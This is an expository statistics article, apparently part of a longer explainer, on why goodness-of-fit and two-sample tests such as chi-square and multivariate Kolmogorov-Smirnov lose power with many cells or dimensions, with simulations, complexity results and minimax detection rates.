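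Subtracting O also removes chance variation from (O − E)². If a cell's true probability is q, then (O − E)² averages about nq + n²(q − p)², where the nq term is chance variation. Since O averages nq, subtracting it leaves n²(q − p)², which is never negative. Moving observations out of rare cells therefore can't lower the statistic's average, though it can lower the average of Pearson's statistic. When the most common cell's probability rises from 0.134 to 0.25, the truncated statistic rises by about two of its standard deviations.

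The truncated test must be calibrated by simulation, because its statistic has no standard distribution that holds for every null hypothesis. It did well against the sparse change in the simulation with 400 observations. But Balakrishnan and Wasserman found that the other tests did better than the truncated test when the change was spread over all the cells, using 200 observations in 2,000 cells and a power-law null hypothesis.

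When the null hypothesis was uniform, all the tests performed about equally well, even with those 200 observations and 2,000 cells. A uniform null makes every expected count the same, so Pearson's denominators are all equal and the floor of 1/k has no effect. This is another advantage of equal-probability cells, but a tester can't always use them. Each possible image or sentence is already a cell, with very unequal probabilities across cells, and equalizing them would require merging a great many.

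### Too many cells, even if none are rare

Having many cells weakens the chi-square test even when the cells are equally likely, because each cell adds noise to the statistic whether or not anything is wrong in it. With 1,000 equally likely cells and plenty of data, the statistic averages 999 and the critical value is 1,074. If only one cell is wrong, its count must be off by nearly nine standard deviations to raise the statistic from its average to the critical value. A test based only on the largest deviation, corrected for checking 1,000 cells, would need a deviation of about four.

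*The Sparse Poisson Means Model* (2015) shows that, with a large number of cells, the chi-square test can detect differences as small as any test can if the change affects many cells slightly. But when only a few cells change, it can be powerless against differences that a test based on the largest deviation would find.

Agresti and Yang showed the effect of finer cells on a fixed sample. They simulated 100 pairs of normally distributed measurements with a correlation of 0.2 and sorted them into tables with more and more cells. They then tested whether the two measurements were independent, once with Pearson's test and once with a test aimed at a steady trend:

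| Table | Cells | Power of Pearson's test | Power of the trend test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 3 | 6 | 23% | 31% |
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 16% | 42% |
| 6 × 6 | 36 | 13% | 47% |
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 9% | 51% |

Finer cells preserve more information about the measurements, which helps the trend test. Pearson's test loses power because it also checks for every other pattern the extra cells make possible.

### How much data the best test needs

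An omnibus test can still work when most of its cells are empty, because repeated observations in the same cell carry information. Suppose a million cells are equally likely and the sample has 10,000 observations. At least 99 percent of the cells are empty. But the sample contains about 50 million pairs of observations, each with a one-in-a-million chance of sharing a cell, so the expected number of shared pairs is about 50, with a standard deviation of about 7. If half of the cells never occur and the other half are twice as likely, the expected number doubles to 100. A test that counts shared pairs can detect this increase without knowing which cells are missing.

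By the same reasoning, the required sample size grows with the square root of the number of cells. Let ε be the total variation distance between the stated and true distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. In the example, ε is 0.5 because the missing cells should have half the probability but have none. With n samples and k equally likely cells, about n²/(2k) pairs should share a cell, with a standard deviation of about n/√(2k). A distribution at distance ε produces at least 2ε²n²/k more pairs than that. This excess is large compared with the standard deviation once n is well above √k/ε², ignoring constant factors.

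No test can improve on this rate for a uniform null hypothesis by more than a constant factor. Balakrishnan and Wasserman attribute this result to Liam Paninski in 2008 and Gregory and Paul Valiant in 2017. They note that the truncated test achieves the rate for every stated distribution, while Pearson's test does not. Estimating all the cell probabilities to the same accuracy would take far more observations, about k/ε².

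A stated distribution is easier to test if nearly all its probability lies in s of the k cells, because the required sample size then falls to about √s/ε². This helps with images, since most arrangements of black and white pixels look like random noise and almost never occur in real data. But even if only one in 10^200 of the possible 28-by-28 images were realistic, 10^36 would remain. If those were about equally likely, detecting a distance of 0.1 would still take about 10^20 images.

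Comparing two unknown distributions is harder than testing a sample against a known one. With a known distribution, the tester can calculate how many pairs of observations should share a cell. When both are unknown, a shared cell in one sample may only mean that the cell is common in both distributions. If the number of cells k exceeds the number of observations, detecting a distance of ε requires about k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) observations in each sample. With 10 billion cells and a distance of 0.1, the best test needs about 10^7 observations if one distribution is known, and about 10^8 from each if neither is.

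Testing a generative model can require less real data, because the model can easily produce one of the two samples. If the generated sample has at least as many observations as there are cells (k), the real sample needs only about √k/ε² observations, the same as if the model's distribution were known. In this case, generating 10 billion observations would reduce the number of real observations needed from 100 million to 10 million.

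But the tester must choose the statistic carefully. Balakrishnan and Wasserman found that enlarging one of the two samples could reduce the power of a two-sample chi-square test. A statistic that summed the absolute differences between the cell proportions did not have this problem in their simulations. *Two-Sample Test for Sparse High Dimensional Multinomial Distributions* (Plunkett and Park, 2017) also avoids small denominators by summing squared differences between proportions and standardizing only the total.

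The table gives approximate sample sizes for a distance of 0.1, again ignoring constants. The first three rows use ten intervals per variable.

| Data | Cells | One distribution known | Both unknown, per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables | 10^3 | 3 × 10^3 | 3 × 10^3 |
| 10 variables | 10^10 | 10^7 | 10^8 |
| 20 variables | 10^20 | 10^12 | 5 × 10^14 |
| 784 black-or-white pixels | 10^236 | 10^120 | 5 × 10^158 |

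The square root makes ten variables manageable with 10 million observations, but it only halves the exponent, from 10^d to 10^(d/2). Each additional variable still multiplies the required sample by about 3.2 if one distribution is known, and by about 4.6 if both are unknown and there are more cells than observations.

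## Why does the empirical distribution function fail beyond one dimension?

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test doesn't use cells, so empty cells don't affect it, and its definition extends to several variables. The joint distribution function F(z) is the probability that an observation is at or below the point z in every coordinate, the empirical version Fₙ(z) is the fraction of the sample that meets this condition, and the statistic is still the largest gap between them. With two variables, Fₙ(z) is the fraction of observations in the region below and to the left of z. The test is harder to define, calibrate and compute with several variables, but each of these problems has a workable remedy when there are only a few. In many dimensions, the test also loses nearly all its power against some large differences between distributions.

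### The choice of direction

On a line, the tester can count from the left or the right with the same result, because the probability above x is one minus the probability at or below x. In the plane, the horizontal and vertical lines through a point z create four quadrants, and the probability of the lower-left one does not determine the probability of the upper-right one. With d variables there are 2^d such regions, called orthants. *The two-dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (Lopes, Reid and Hobson, 2007) points out that, because the orthants' probabilities must add up to 1, there are 2^d − 1 independent ways to define a distribution function. That is 3 ways for two variables and 1,023 for ten.

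The choice of direction can change the statistic. Suppose sample A has points at (0, 1) and (1, 0), while sample B has two points at (1, 1). If the tester counts points down and to the left, the largest gap is 1/2, because half of A and none of B has a first coordinate of 0. If the tester counts up and to the right, the region starting at (1, 1) contains all of B and none of A, so the gap is 1.

In 1983 the astronomer John Peacock proposed trying every direction and keeping the largest gap. In a sample of n points, pairing each horizontal coordinate with each vertical one gives n² corners, and therefore 4n² quadrants. In 1987 Giovanni Fasano and Alberto Franceschini reduced this to 4n by placing corners only at the observations themselves. Their version spread widely after *Numerical Recipes* published code for it.

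Some software departs further from the definition. Lopes and colleagues found that a program presented by its author as a fast version of Peacock's test reported a distance of 0.002 between a file of 1,024 points and itself. They also criticized ROOT, CERN's data-analysis software, which binned the data, ran a one-variable test on each coordinate and averaged the two results. That procedure can't detect a difference in how the two coordinates are paired. Its output also depended on the number of bins, rising from 0.06 with 40 bins to 0.39 with 4,000 for one pair of files.

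*Accelerated Computation of a High Dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance* (Hagen, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) extends Fasano and Franceschini's version to any number of variables, d, in a test called ddKS. The test divides the space around each observation in both samples into 2^d orthants and compares the proportion of each sample that falls in each orthant. In trials on six kinds of data, ddKS could always tell the samples apart with a modest number of observations, while each rival method did badly on at least one kind. But the trials covered only two to seven dimensions. As the dimension rose over that range, ddKS needed more observations to detect a difference in spread, or to distinguish points on a diagonal line from points spread evenly through a cube.

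Placing quadrant corners only at observations can make the statistic unstable. *Efficient and Stable Multi-Dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance* (Jacobs and Phillips, 2025) gives an example in which nearly all the points lie close to a rising diagonal. One stretch of the diagonal contains a quarter of sample B, then half of sample A, then another quarter of sample B, and the samples balance elsewhere. A quadrant with its corner on the diagonal can cut this stretch only once, so the largest gap is about 1/4. But a single extra observation to one side of the diagonal can be the corner of a quadrant that contains exactly the half of sample A, which raises the gap to 1/2. If such an observation appears in only some samples, the statistic jumps between 1/4 and 1/2 by chance.

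Jacobs and Phillips therefore return to a definition that Peter Bickel used in 1969, which uses a single direction but allows corners anywhere. One direction is enough for consistency because the joint distribution function determines the whole distribution, so the largest gap is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Other directions may give more power against a particular difference, and a tester can use them by reversing the signs of some coordinates and repeating the calculation.

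The statistic still depends on the direction of the axes, so rotating them can change its value. This hardly matters for height and weight, which are natural axes, but it can matter for positions in space, which often have no natural axes. Changing the units of a variable, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, has no effect, which Jacobs and Phillips count as an advantage over tests based on straight-line distances.

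### Critical values without a table

In the web article *Beware the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test!*, the astronomer Eric Feigelson and the statistician Jogesh Babu wrote that no test based on the empirical distribution function can be applied in two or more dimensions, because there is no unique way to order the points and a statistic based on some chosen order is not distribution-free. The user pedrofigueira asked for an explanation on the statistics forum Cross Validated, in *why cant one generalize the kolmogorov smirnov test to 2 or more*, and a respondent called the claim too strong. The respondent argued that the joint distribution function is well defined and the tester only has to compare its values with those of the empirical version, but agreed that the statistic is not distribution-free.

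The one-variable test is distribution-free because the tester can replace each observation X with F₀(X). With several variables, the tester can transform each coordinate this way, but any dependence between the coordinates remains and affects the critical value.

Two extreme null hypotheses show how much the critical value can depend on the relationship between coordinates. Both have two coordinates, each evenly spread between 0 and 1. Under the first, the coordinates are always equal, so every point lies on the rising diagonal. The statistic is then the same as for one variable, with a critical value of 1.36/√n at the 5 percent level. Under the second, the coordinates always add up to 1, so every point lies on the falling diagonal. The rectangle below and to the left of z then contains an interval of that diagonal, and both ends of the interval vary with z. The largest gap over all intervals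 is the statistic of Kuiper's one-variable test, which has a critical value of 1.75/√n at the same level. A tester who used 1.36/√n for the second null hypothesis would reject it 32 percent of the time when it was true.

Ana Justel, Daniel Peña and Ruben Zamar restored the distribution-free property in 1997 by transforming the variables in sequence. The tester replaces the first variable with its percentile under the null hypothesis, the second with its percentile given the first, and so on. If the null hypothesis is true, the new coordinates are independent and evenly spread, so the same table works for every continuous null hypothesis with the same number of variables. But the tester must know all the conditional distributions, and the result can depend on the order of the variables, which for ten variables has about 3.6 million possibilities.

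Calibration by simulation is simpler. Feigelson and Babu accepted it, according to a comment in the same thread that quotes their article as saying "the bootstrap can come to the rescue." For a stated distribution, it works as it does with one variable. For two samples, the tester pools the observations, shuffles them and divides them again. If both samples came from the same distribution, every division was equally likely, so the real statistic should exceed 95 percent of the shuffled ones only about 5 percent of the time. Bickel proved that a test using all possible divisions has the right error rate. The number of divisions grows exponentially with the sample size, but a random selection of them also works. Jacobs and Phillips used 100 shuffles in one comparison.

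They also derived thresholds that cap the error rate without shuffling, but these are very conservative. For two variables and 10,000 observations per sample, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.11 at the 5 percent level, although chance gaps in samples of that size are usually below 0.03. Shuffling gives a much lower threshold, but the tester must recompute the statistic for every shuffle.

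### Finding the largest gap

With one variable, the tester finds the largest gap by checking just before and just after each observation. With n observations of d variables, the point where the gap is largest may take each coordinate from a different observation, so there are about n^d points to check. For 1,000 observations of ten variables, that is 10^30 points.

If the null hypothesis is the uniform distribution on the unit cube, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the star discrepancy, which mathematicians use to bound the error of estimating an integral by averaging a function over a set of points. Doerr, Gnewuch and Wahlström (2014), in *Calculation of Discrepancy Measures and Applications*, survey ways to compute it and note that the definition extends to other distributions. For n observations of d variables, an exact algorithm from 1996 takes about n^(1+d/2) steps. With 1,000 observations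 of ten variables, that is 10^18 steps, or about 30 years at a billion steps per second. With twenty variables, it is 10^33 steps.

Computing the star discrepancy is NP-hard when the number of dimensions can vary. An algorithm that ran in time polynomial in n and d would therefore lead to fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

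But NP-hardness does not rule out a running time such as 2^d·n², which would be manageable for ten variables because 2^10 is only about 1,000. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in f(d)·n^c steps, where f is any computable function and the exponent c does not depend on d. Giannopoulos, Knauer and colleagues (2011), in *Hardness of discrepancy computation and epsilon-net verification in high dimension*, proved that computing the star discrepancy is W[1]-hard in d, so it has no such algorithm unless many other problems that are widely believed to lack one have one too. They also showed that the exponent of n must grow at least in proportion to d if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. That hypothesis holds that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time in the worst case.

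Giannopoulos and colleagues proved a similar result for two samples, colored red and blue, when the boxes can start anywhere. They start with the problem of finding k people in a network who all know one another, and use two dimensions for each member of the group, or 2k in total. Each pair of dimensions has a blue point for every person in the network, with red points placed so that any box containing two blue points from the same pair of dimensions also contains a red one. More red points do the same for blue points that represent two people who don't know each other. A box with no red points can then contain k of these blue points, plus one at the origin, only if the network has such a group. A fast way to find the best box would therefore find the group.

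The ddKS statistic takes about 2^d·N² steps, where N is the combined size of the two samples, so it is fixed-parameter tractable in d. This is consistent with the hardness results because ddKS checks only corners at the observations and can miss the largest gap.

Approximating the gap works well for a few variables. The empirical distribution function already has a chance error of about 1/√n, so there is little point in computing the gap more precisely than that. Jacobs and Phillips place corners on a grid with about d/ε evenly spaced ranks along each axis for an error of ε. With two variables and about a million points per sample, this took 0.2 seconds, while checking every corner took 4.2 hours. They also describe fast methods for three and four variables, which they consider hard to program. The grid has (d/ε)^d corners, so ten variables with an error of 0.01 would again require 10^30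 corners.

A tester can avoid the search by averaging the squared gap over all corners instead of finding the largest gap. If the reference distribution is uniform over the cube, an exact formula gives this average in about d·n² steps. For n = 50,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels, each with d = 3,072 numbers, that is about 8 trillion steps, which a modern computer can manage.

Another shortcut, from Hagen and colleagues, compares the observations' distances from d + 1 corners of the data space. With 100 points per sample in 1,000 dimensions, it took about 4 seconds and had nearly 100 percent power to distinguish points on the main diagonal of a cube from points spread evenly through it. This case was easy because a one-variable test on distance from the corner at the origin would tell the samples apart. Nearly all the evenly spread points are between 17.5 and 19 units from that corner,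 while the distances of points on the diagonal range from 0 to 31.6.

Other researchers apply the original Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to one variable or one projection at a time. *Refereeing the Referees* (2024) compares tests for generative models in physics, including one that averages the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistics for the separate variables. The paper says this average is not expected to be directly sensitive to correlations between the variables.

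### The accuracy of the empirical distribution function

Even with unlimited computing time, the test must distinguish a real gap from a chance one. Nalisnick and colleagues wrote that empirical distribution functions lose statistical power exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. However, the empirical distribution function's accuracy as an estimate of the true one declines much more slowly.

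With one variable and n observations, the probability that the largest gap between the empirical distribution function and the true one exceeds ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved this in 1956 with an unspecified constant in place of the 2, and Massart, in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, showed that the constant can be 2 but no smaller. With 50,000 observations, the empirical distribution function is therefore within 0.006 of the true one everywhere, with 95 percent probability.

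With d variables, the same bound holds for any single corner, because the number of observations in its box behaves like the number of heads in n coin tosses. There are infinitely many corners, but nearby ones have nearly the same observations in their boxes, so it is enough to bound the error on a grid of about (d/ε)^d corners. The probability of a large error somewhere on the grid is at most the number of corners times the probability at one corner. Because the probability at each corner falls exponentially in n, the sample only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of corners, which is d·ln(d/ε).

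Jacobs and Phillips use a more refined argument to derive a required sample size proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², where δ is the accepted probability of failure. For a fixed accuracy, doubling the number of variables therefore only about doubles the sample needed. They contrast this with a survey that describes the requirement as exponential in the dimension.

Michael Naaman published a much more optimistic bound in 2021, but it can't hold for data with thousands of dimensions. It puts the probability of a gap larger than ε at no more than d(n + 1)·exp(−2nε²). For 50,000 images with 3,072 numbers each, this would keep the empirical distribution function within 0.015 of the true one with 95 percent probability. That contradicts Benjamin Doerr's proof, in *A Lower Bound for the Discrepancy of a Random Point Set* (2012), that for evenly spread data the typical largest gap is at least a constant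 times √(d/n).

His proof builds a box in which small chance errors accumulate, and a version with these numbers shows the conflict. On average, 16.3 of the 50,000 observations fall in the top 1/3,072 of each axis. On about 1,655 of the axes, 16 or fewer fall there, and the average on those axes is 13.3. If the tester trims the top slice from just those axes, the remaining box has a volume of about 0.58 but contains about 0.64 of the sample. The gap of 0.06 is four times Naaman's bound and ten times the limit for one variable.

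Aistleitner and Hofer (2012), in *Probabilistic discrepancy bound for Monte Carlo point sets*, proved an upper bound of the same order, showing that the gap is at most about 12.6·√(d/n) with high probability. *Star Discrepancy Subset Selection* (2021) combines this with Doerr's lower bound to show that the gap grows like √(d/n). For the 50,000 images, the constant of 12.6 is too large to be useful, because it gives a limit of 3.1 and the gap can't exceed 1. A guarantee of 0.05 would take about 200 million images, far fewer than exponential growth in the dimension, here 3,072, would require.

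### The disappearing signal

The exponential loss occurs because a large difference between two distributions may produce only a tiny gap between their distribution functions. For example, suppose the null hypothesis is an even spread over the unit cube, with density 1 everywhere. Give each coordinate a sign, −1 if it is in the lower half of its axis and +1 if it is in the upper half. Let the true density be

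f(x) = 1 + s(x₁)·s(x₂)·…·s(x_d)

where s is the sign. The product is always +1 or −1, so the density is 2 in half of the orthants around the center of the cube and 0 in the other half. Half of the cube is therefore empty, and the total variation distance from the null hypothesis is 1/2.

The product averages to zero over any one coordinate because the two signs cancel. The variables in any set of d − 1 or fewer are therefore independent and uniformly distributed, as the null hypothesis states.

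The gap between the two distribution functions at z is the integral of the product over the box from the origin to z. This integral splits into d factors, one per axis. Each factor starts at 0, falls to −1/2 at the middle of the axis and returns to 0 at the end, so its absolute value is at most 1/2. The largest gap is therefore (1/2)^d, at the center of the cube.

Chance gaps are at least about 1/√n, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs on the order of 4^d observations to detect a gap of 2^(−d). The table compares this with the best omnibus test on the 2^d cells formed by cutting each axis in half. That test needs about √k/ε² observations, where k is 2^d and ε is 1/2. Both columns ignore constants.

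| Variables | Largest gap | Observations for Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Observations for the best test on cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 1,000 | 23 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 10^6 | 130 |
| 20 | 10^(−6) | 10^12 | 4,000 |
| 100 | 10^(−30) | 10^60 | 5 × 10^15 |

A test that averages the squared gaps instead of taking the largest does slightly worse and needs on the order of 4.9^d observations. Weighting the gaps by their chance variation, as the Anderson-Darling test does for one variable, would help. The box at the center has a probability of only 2^(−d) under the null hypothesis, so chance gaps there are unusually small. A test of that one box would need on the order of 2^d observations, which is still about a million with 20 variables.

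The underlying problem is the shape of the boxes. In 3,072 dimensions, a box with equal sides must extend to 0.9998 on every axis to contain half of a uniform distribution. A box that stops near the middle of just 20 axes contains about a millionth of it. Therefore, only boxes that include nearly all the values of nearly all the variables can produce a sizable gap.

Such boxes are still useful when a departure involves only a few variables. If the sign pattern affects m of the d variables, the tester can extend the box to the top of the other axes, and the largest gap is 2^(−m). If a single variable's own distribution changes, the full one-variable gap remains, although chance gaps are larger than in a one-variable test. The example is artificial, and a faulty generative model will often also have errors in single variables or pairs. But an omnibus test should detect any departure, and with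 a realistic sample this one can't detect a departure that empties half of the space.

Versions of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test that place corners only at the observations can miss even a large change in a single variable. Suppose there are 100 independent variables and 10,000 observations in the two samples combined. Take one observation as the corner and consider two others. In any given coordinate, the corner lies between the other two with probability 1/3, and otherwise they are on the same side of it. They therefore share an orthant with probability (2/3)^100, or about 2 in 10^18. There are about 5 × 10^11 ways to choose a corner and two other observations, so almost certainly no orthant contains two others. The largest gap between the samples then amounts to one or two observations, whatever the distributions are. This holds even if one variable has shifted so far that the two samples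 no longer overlap in it, a change that any one-variable test would detect.

In the sign example with 20 variables, there are about a million cells, and half of them never occur. Counting shared pairs needs only 10,000 observations in this case, whereas the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs about a trillion.

A tester who knew to check the product of each observation's signs would need only seven observations to reject the null hypothesis at the 1 percent level, whether there are 20 variables or 3,072. Under the null hypothesis, the product is equally likely to be +1 or −1, but under the true distribution it is always +1. The probability that all seven products are +1 is therefore 1 in 128 under the null hypothesis.

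## Is the difficulty in the tests or in the problem itself?

Counting shared pairs can detect the sign pattern with far fewer observations than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs, so part of the difficulty lies in the tests. Statisticians study how well the best possible test does in the worst case to find the part that no test can avoid.

### Worst-case analysis

A test's worst-case power is its lowest power, at a given sample size n, against any distribution at least a distance ε from the stated one. The best test has the highest worst-case power. Balakrishnan and Wasserman define the smallest detectable distance as the smallest ε at which the best test has a worst-case power of one half, an arbitrary threshold. The detection rate describes how this distance shrinks as n grows.

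Proving that a distance is undetectable requires ruling out every possible test, whereas a single successful test proves that it is detectable. The usual method is to choose a large collection of alternative distributions and pick one at random. A test's lowest power over the collection can't exceed its average power, which is its power against data produced by picking a distribution this way and drawing the whole sample from it. If such data look almost exactly like data from the stated distribution, every test must fail against at least one member of the collection.

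The statistician Lucien Le Cam showed that when all the distributions have densities with respect to a common measure, a useful test exists if no such mixture comes close to the null hypothesis. Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2026), in *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses*, extended the criterion to distributions without a common measure.

### No power without assumptions

For continuous data, no test has worst-case power above its significance level unless the tester assumes something about the alternatives. This holds even for a single variable, at any sample size and any total variation distance from the null below 1. Balakrishnan and Wasserman credit the result to Le Cam (1973), in *Convergence of Estimates Under Dimensionality Restrictions*, and Barron (1989), in *Uniformly Powerful Goodness of Fit Tests*.

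Suppose the null hypothesis is a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. We can construct alternatives by dividing the range into k equal cells and tossing a coin for each one to decide whether all of its probability goes into its left or right half. Each of the 2^k possible distributions leaves half of the range empty, so its total variation distance from the null hypothesis is 1/2. But to a tester who doesn't know the coin tosses, the first observation in a cell is equally likely to fall anywhere in it. Only a second observation in the same cell is informative, because it must land in the same half as the first.

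With n observations, the probability that any two share a cell is at most about n²/(2k). For 1,000 observations and a billion cells, that is 0.0005. A test at the 5 percent level therefore has an average power of at most 5.05 percent over these distributions, and its power against some of them is no higher than that. No fixed sample size is enough, because for any n there is a k large enough to keep the average power close to 5 percent. The same argument holds for larger distances. For example, the distance is 0.99 if each cell's probability goes into a randomly chosen hundredth of the cell instead of a half.

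The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is still consistent, meaning that its power against any one of these distributions tends to 1 as the sample grows. But with a billion cells, the two distribution functions are never more than 5 × 10^(−10) apart, and the critical value falls that low only at about 7 × 10^18 observations. Worst-case analysis fixes the sample size first and then allows distributions with arbitrarily fine patterns.

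Barron's theorem covers alternatives that change the probabilities of the cells in a given partition. He proved that a test's error probabilities can fall exponentially with the sample size if the effective number of cells grows no faster than the sample. This number leaves out cells that together hold a negligible part of the null distribution. With many more effective cells than observations, a test that counts pairs of observations in the same cell can still have high power, but its error probabilities can't fall exponentially.

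A related result limits what a tester can conclude when two samples look alike. Hore and Barber (2026), in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, studied upper confidence limits on the total variation distance between two distributions. Such a limit is computed from the samples and should be at least as large as the true distance 95 percent of the time. They proved that for continuous distributions, any limit that is valid without assumptions must equal 1, the largest possible distance, at least 95 percent of the time, even if both samples came from the same distribution. Two samples from continuous distributions almost never share a value, so the data can't rule out that the distributions occupy separate but finely interleaved sets. A lower limit is much easier to find, because it only requires one event that is clearly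 more frequent in one sample.

Some assumption is therefore necessary. Ermakov (2023), in *On uniformly consistent nonparametric tests*, considered possible densities that form a bounded convex set around the stated one, with distance measured by, for example, the average squared difference. The paper shows that the smallest detectable distance can shrink to zero only if the set is relatively compact, meaning that for any accuracy, some finite list of densities approximates every member. No finite list approximates all the coin-toss patterns, because finer cells keep producing new ones. Limiting how fast a density can change excludes these patterns, because the density can then no longer jump between 0 and 2 within a billionth of the range.

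### The rate for smooth densities

Statisticians describe smoothness with a number s. If s = 1, the density changes by at most a constant L times the distance between two points. If s = 2, its slope obeys a limit of this kind, and larger values of s mean smoother densities. Yuri Ingster found the detection rate for smooth densities of one variable, and Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama (2016), in *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality*, extended it to any number of variables. They used the L2 distance, which is the square root of the average of (f − f₀)² over the unit cube and is always at least twice the total variation distance. For a uniform null hypothesis, the smallest detectable L2 distance is, up to a constant,

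ε ≈ n^(−2s/(4s + d))

The exponent follows from two requirements, one on the cell size and one on the sample size. Suppose the tester cuts each axis into b intervals, which gives b^d cells. A bump that fits inside one cell can be only about b^(−s) high, since the density can't rise any faster. Cell counts can miss such a bump, so detecting a difference of size ε requires b to be about ε^(−1/s). The best test on k equally likely cells needs about √k/ε² observations, which is b^(d/2)/ε² when k = b^d. Substituting for b gives n ≈ ε^(−(4s + d)/(2s)), which is the same formula solved for n.

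To prove that no test does better, Arias-Castro and colleagues added or subtracted a small bump in each cell, choosing the sign at random. As with the coin tosses, a cell with only one observation gives no information about its sign. They showed that if ε is below a certain constant times the rate, the probabilities of a type I error and a worst-case type II error add up to at least 1/2 for every test.

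Halving the detectable distance multiplies the required sample size by 4 × 2^(d/(2s)). The table also gives the theorem's number of cells for a million observations, with n^(2/(4s + d)) intervals per axis, rounded down.

| Variables | Sample growth to halve the distance, s = 1 | Sample growth, s = 2 | Cells for a million observations, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 times | 4.8 times | 251 |
| 10 | 128 times | 23 times | 2.8 × 10^8 |
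| 100 | 2^52, or 4.5 × 10^15 times | 1.3 × 10^8 times | 1 |

Extra smoothness greatly reduces the growth factor, but it must increase in proportion to the number of variables to keep that factor constant. With 100 variables, a factor of 128 requires s = 10. The theorem's constants also depend on s, d and L, so the factors show how fast the required sample grows but not how large it is to begin with.

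A chi-square test attains this rate. Its statistic omits Pearson's denominators, which make no difference under a uniform null hypothesis. The prescribed cells break every rule about minimum expected counts. With ten variables and a million observations, there are seven intervals per axis and about 280 cells for each observation. Arias-Castro and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating the test by simulation. With 36 or more variables and a million observations, the formula gives only one interval per axis, so a single cell holds all the data and the test cannot detect any departure from the null hypothesis.

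The same rate applies to two-sample tests, with n as the size of the smaller sample. Comparing two unknown distributions required extra data with discrete cells, but it doesn't here because the smoothness conditions cap the density and so rule out very common cells.

Some null hypotheses can be much harder to test than others. Balakrishnan and Wasserman proved that for s = 1 and total variation distance, testing a uniform distribution on a bounded region has the same rate and is the hardest case for a region of that size. Heavy tails make testing harder still, because the distribution covers an unbounded range. For a one-variable Pareto null distribution with tail probability falling like 1/√x, halving the distance multiplies the required sample size by about 11, compared with 5.7 for a uniform one. Balakrishnan and Wasserman also showed that equal-width cells can be suboptimal when the null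 distribution is not uniform, and designed a partition whose cell widths adapt to the null density.

A tester rarely knows how smooth the true density is. Arias-Castro and colleagues, again following Ingster, run the chi-square test with 2, 4, 8 and more intervals per axis and raise the critical values to allow for the repeated testing. In their analysis, this increases the smallest detectable distance by a factor of only about √(log n). For ten variables and a million observations, the procedure runs three tests, with 2, 4 and 8 intervals per axis.

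### The empty cube

Arias-Castro and colleagues also give a simpler argument for the curse of dimensionality. For d variables, the box covering the middle half of every axis, from 1/4 to 3/4, contains 2^(−d) of a uniform distribution. With a million observations, the expected number in the box is about 977 for ten variables, about one for twenty and 0.0009 for thirty, so with thirty variables the box is empty with probability 99.9 percent. If two densities differ only inside the box, such a sample almost certainly contains no information about the difference. The same holds for other distributions whose density stays below a fixed limit, and the box is usually empty once the number of variables is well above the logarithm of the sample size.

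This argument alone proves less than the theorem. If two densities never exceed 2 and agree outside the box, the probabilities of any event under them differ by at most about two in a billion, which few testers would care about. The theorem's bumps are spread over the whole cube, so together they can make a much larger difference even though each is hard to detect. The empty box does show how little of the space a large sample covers.

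### Rates that do not depend on the dimension

Arias-Castro and colleagues were responding to decades of papers on high-dimensional two-sample tests that hardly mentioned the curse of dimensionality. Some of these papers reported tests that could detect differences of about 1/√n in any number of dimensions, so that detecting a difference half as large takes only four times as many samples. These results assume that the true density is f₀ + t·h, where the function h, the direction of departure from f₀, stays fixed and only its size t shrinks as the sample grows. The test then has to detect one pattern, whose effect on the statistic is a fixed multiple of t, against chance variation of about 1/√n.

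That fixed multiple can grow exponentially with the dimension. In the sign example, suppose the density is 1 + t times the product of the signs. The largest gap between the distribution functions is t/2^d, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detects the departure once t is well above 2^d/√n. The detectable t shrinks as 1/√n in any dimension, so halving t quadruples the sample needed. But with 20 variables, even the largest possible departure, t = 1, takes about a trillion observations to detect.

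Statisticians disagree about whether a fixed direction is a fair standard. *On the statistical analysis of grouped data* (2024) describes departures that shrink toward the null hypothesis at this pace as the usual choice in goodness-of-fit studies. Balakrishnan and Wasserman acknowledge that such departures allow very precise comparisons of power in well-behaved, low-dimensional models, but say the mathematical tools behind them often fail in high dimensions. Arias-Castro and colleagues accept the approach when the tester has prior information, or for a one-sample test, where a departure can be described relative to a known distribution. They find it hard to justify for two unknown distributions. Large-sample theory is supposed to approximate what happens with a large but finite sample, and they ask what it means for h to stay fixed while the sample grows without limit. They also point out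 that the power of kernel tests can fall as the dimension grows, even in the simple case where both distributions are normal.

The hardest alternatives under the worst-case standard are random patterns of tiny bumps, and a faulty simulator or network is unlikely to produce exactly those. A tester who expects a particular kind of error may do far better than the worst-case rate. But an omnibus test is supposed to work without such expectations, and a rate that holds separately for each direction of error doesn't show that one sample size is enough for all of them.

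### How many directions a test can cover

Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, showed that any test has substantial power in only a limited number of directions, even with one variable. His result concerns small departures, of size K/√n, in directions that are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two averages to zero under the null hypothesis. For a test with significance level α, he proved that

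Σ (power in direction i − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(e^(K²) − 1)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the number of directions, so the more directions there are, the less extra power (power above α) the test can have in them on average. In the proof, the test is a random variable that equals 1 when it rejects and 0 otherwise. Its variance under the null hypothesis is α(1 − α). Its extra power in a direction is its covariance with that direction's likelihood ratio, and the likelihood ratio has variance e^(K²) − 1. Likelihood ratios for orthogonal directions are uncorrelated, so the test's squared correlations with them add up to at most 1.

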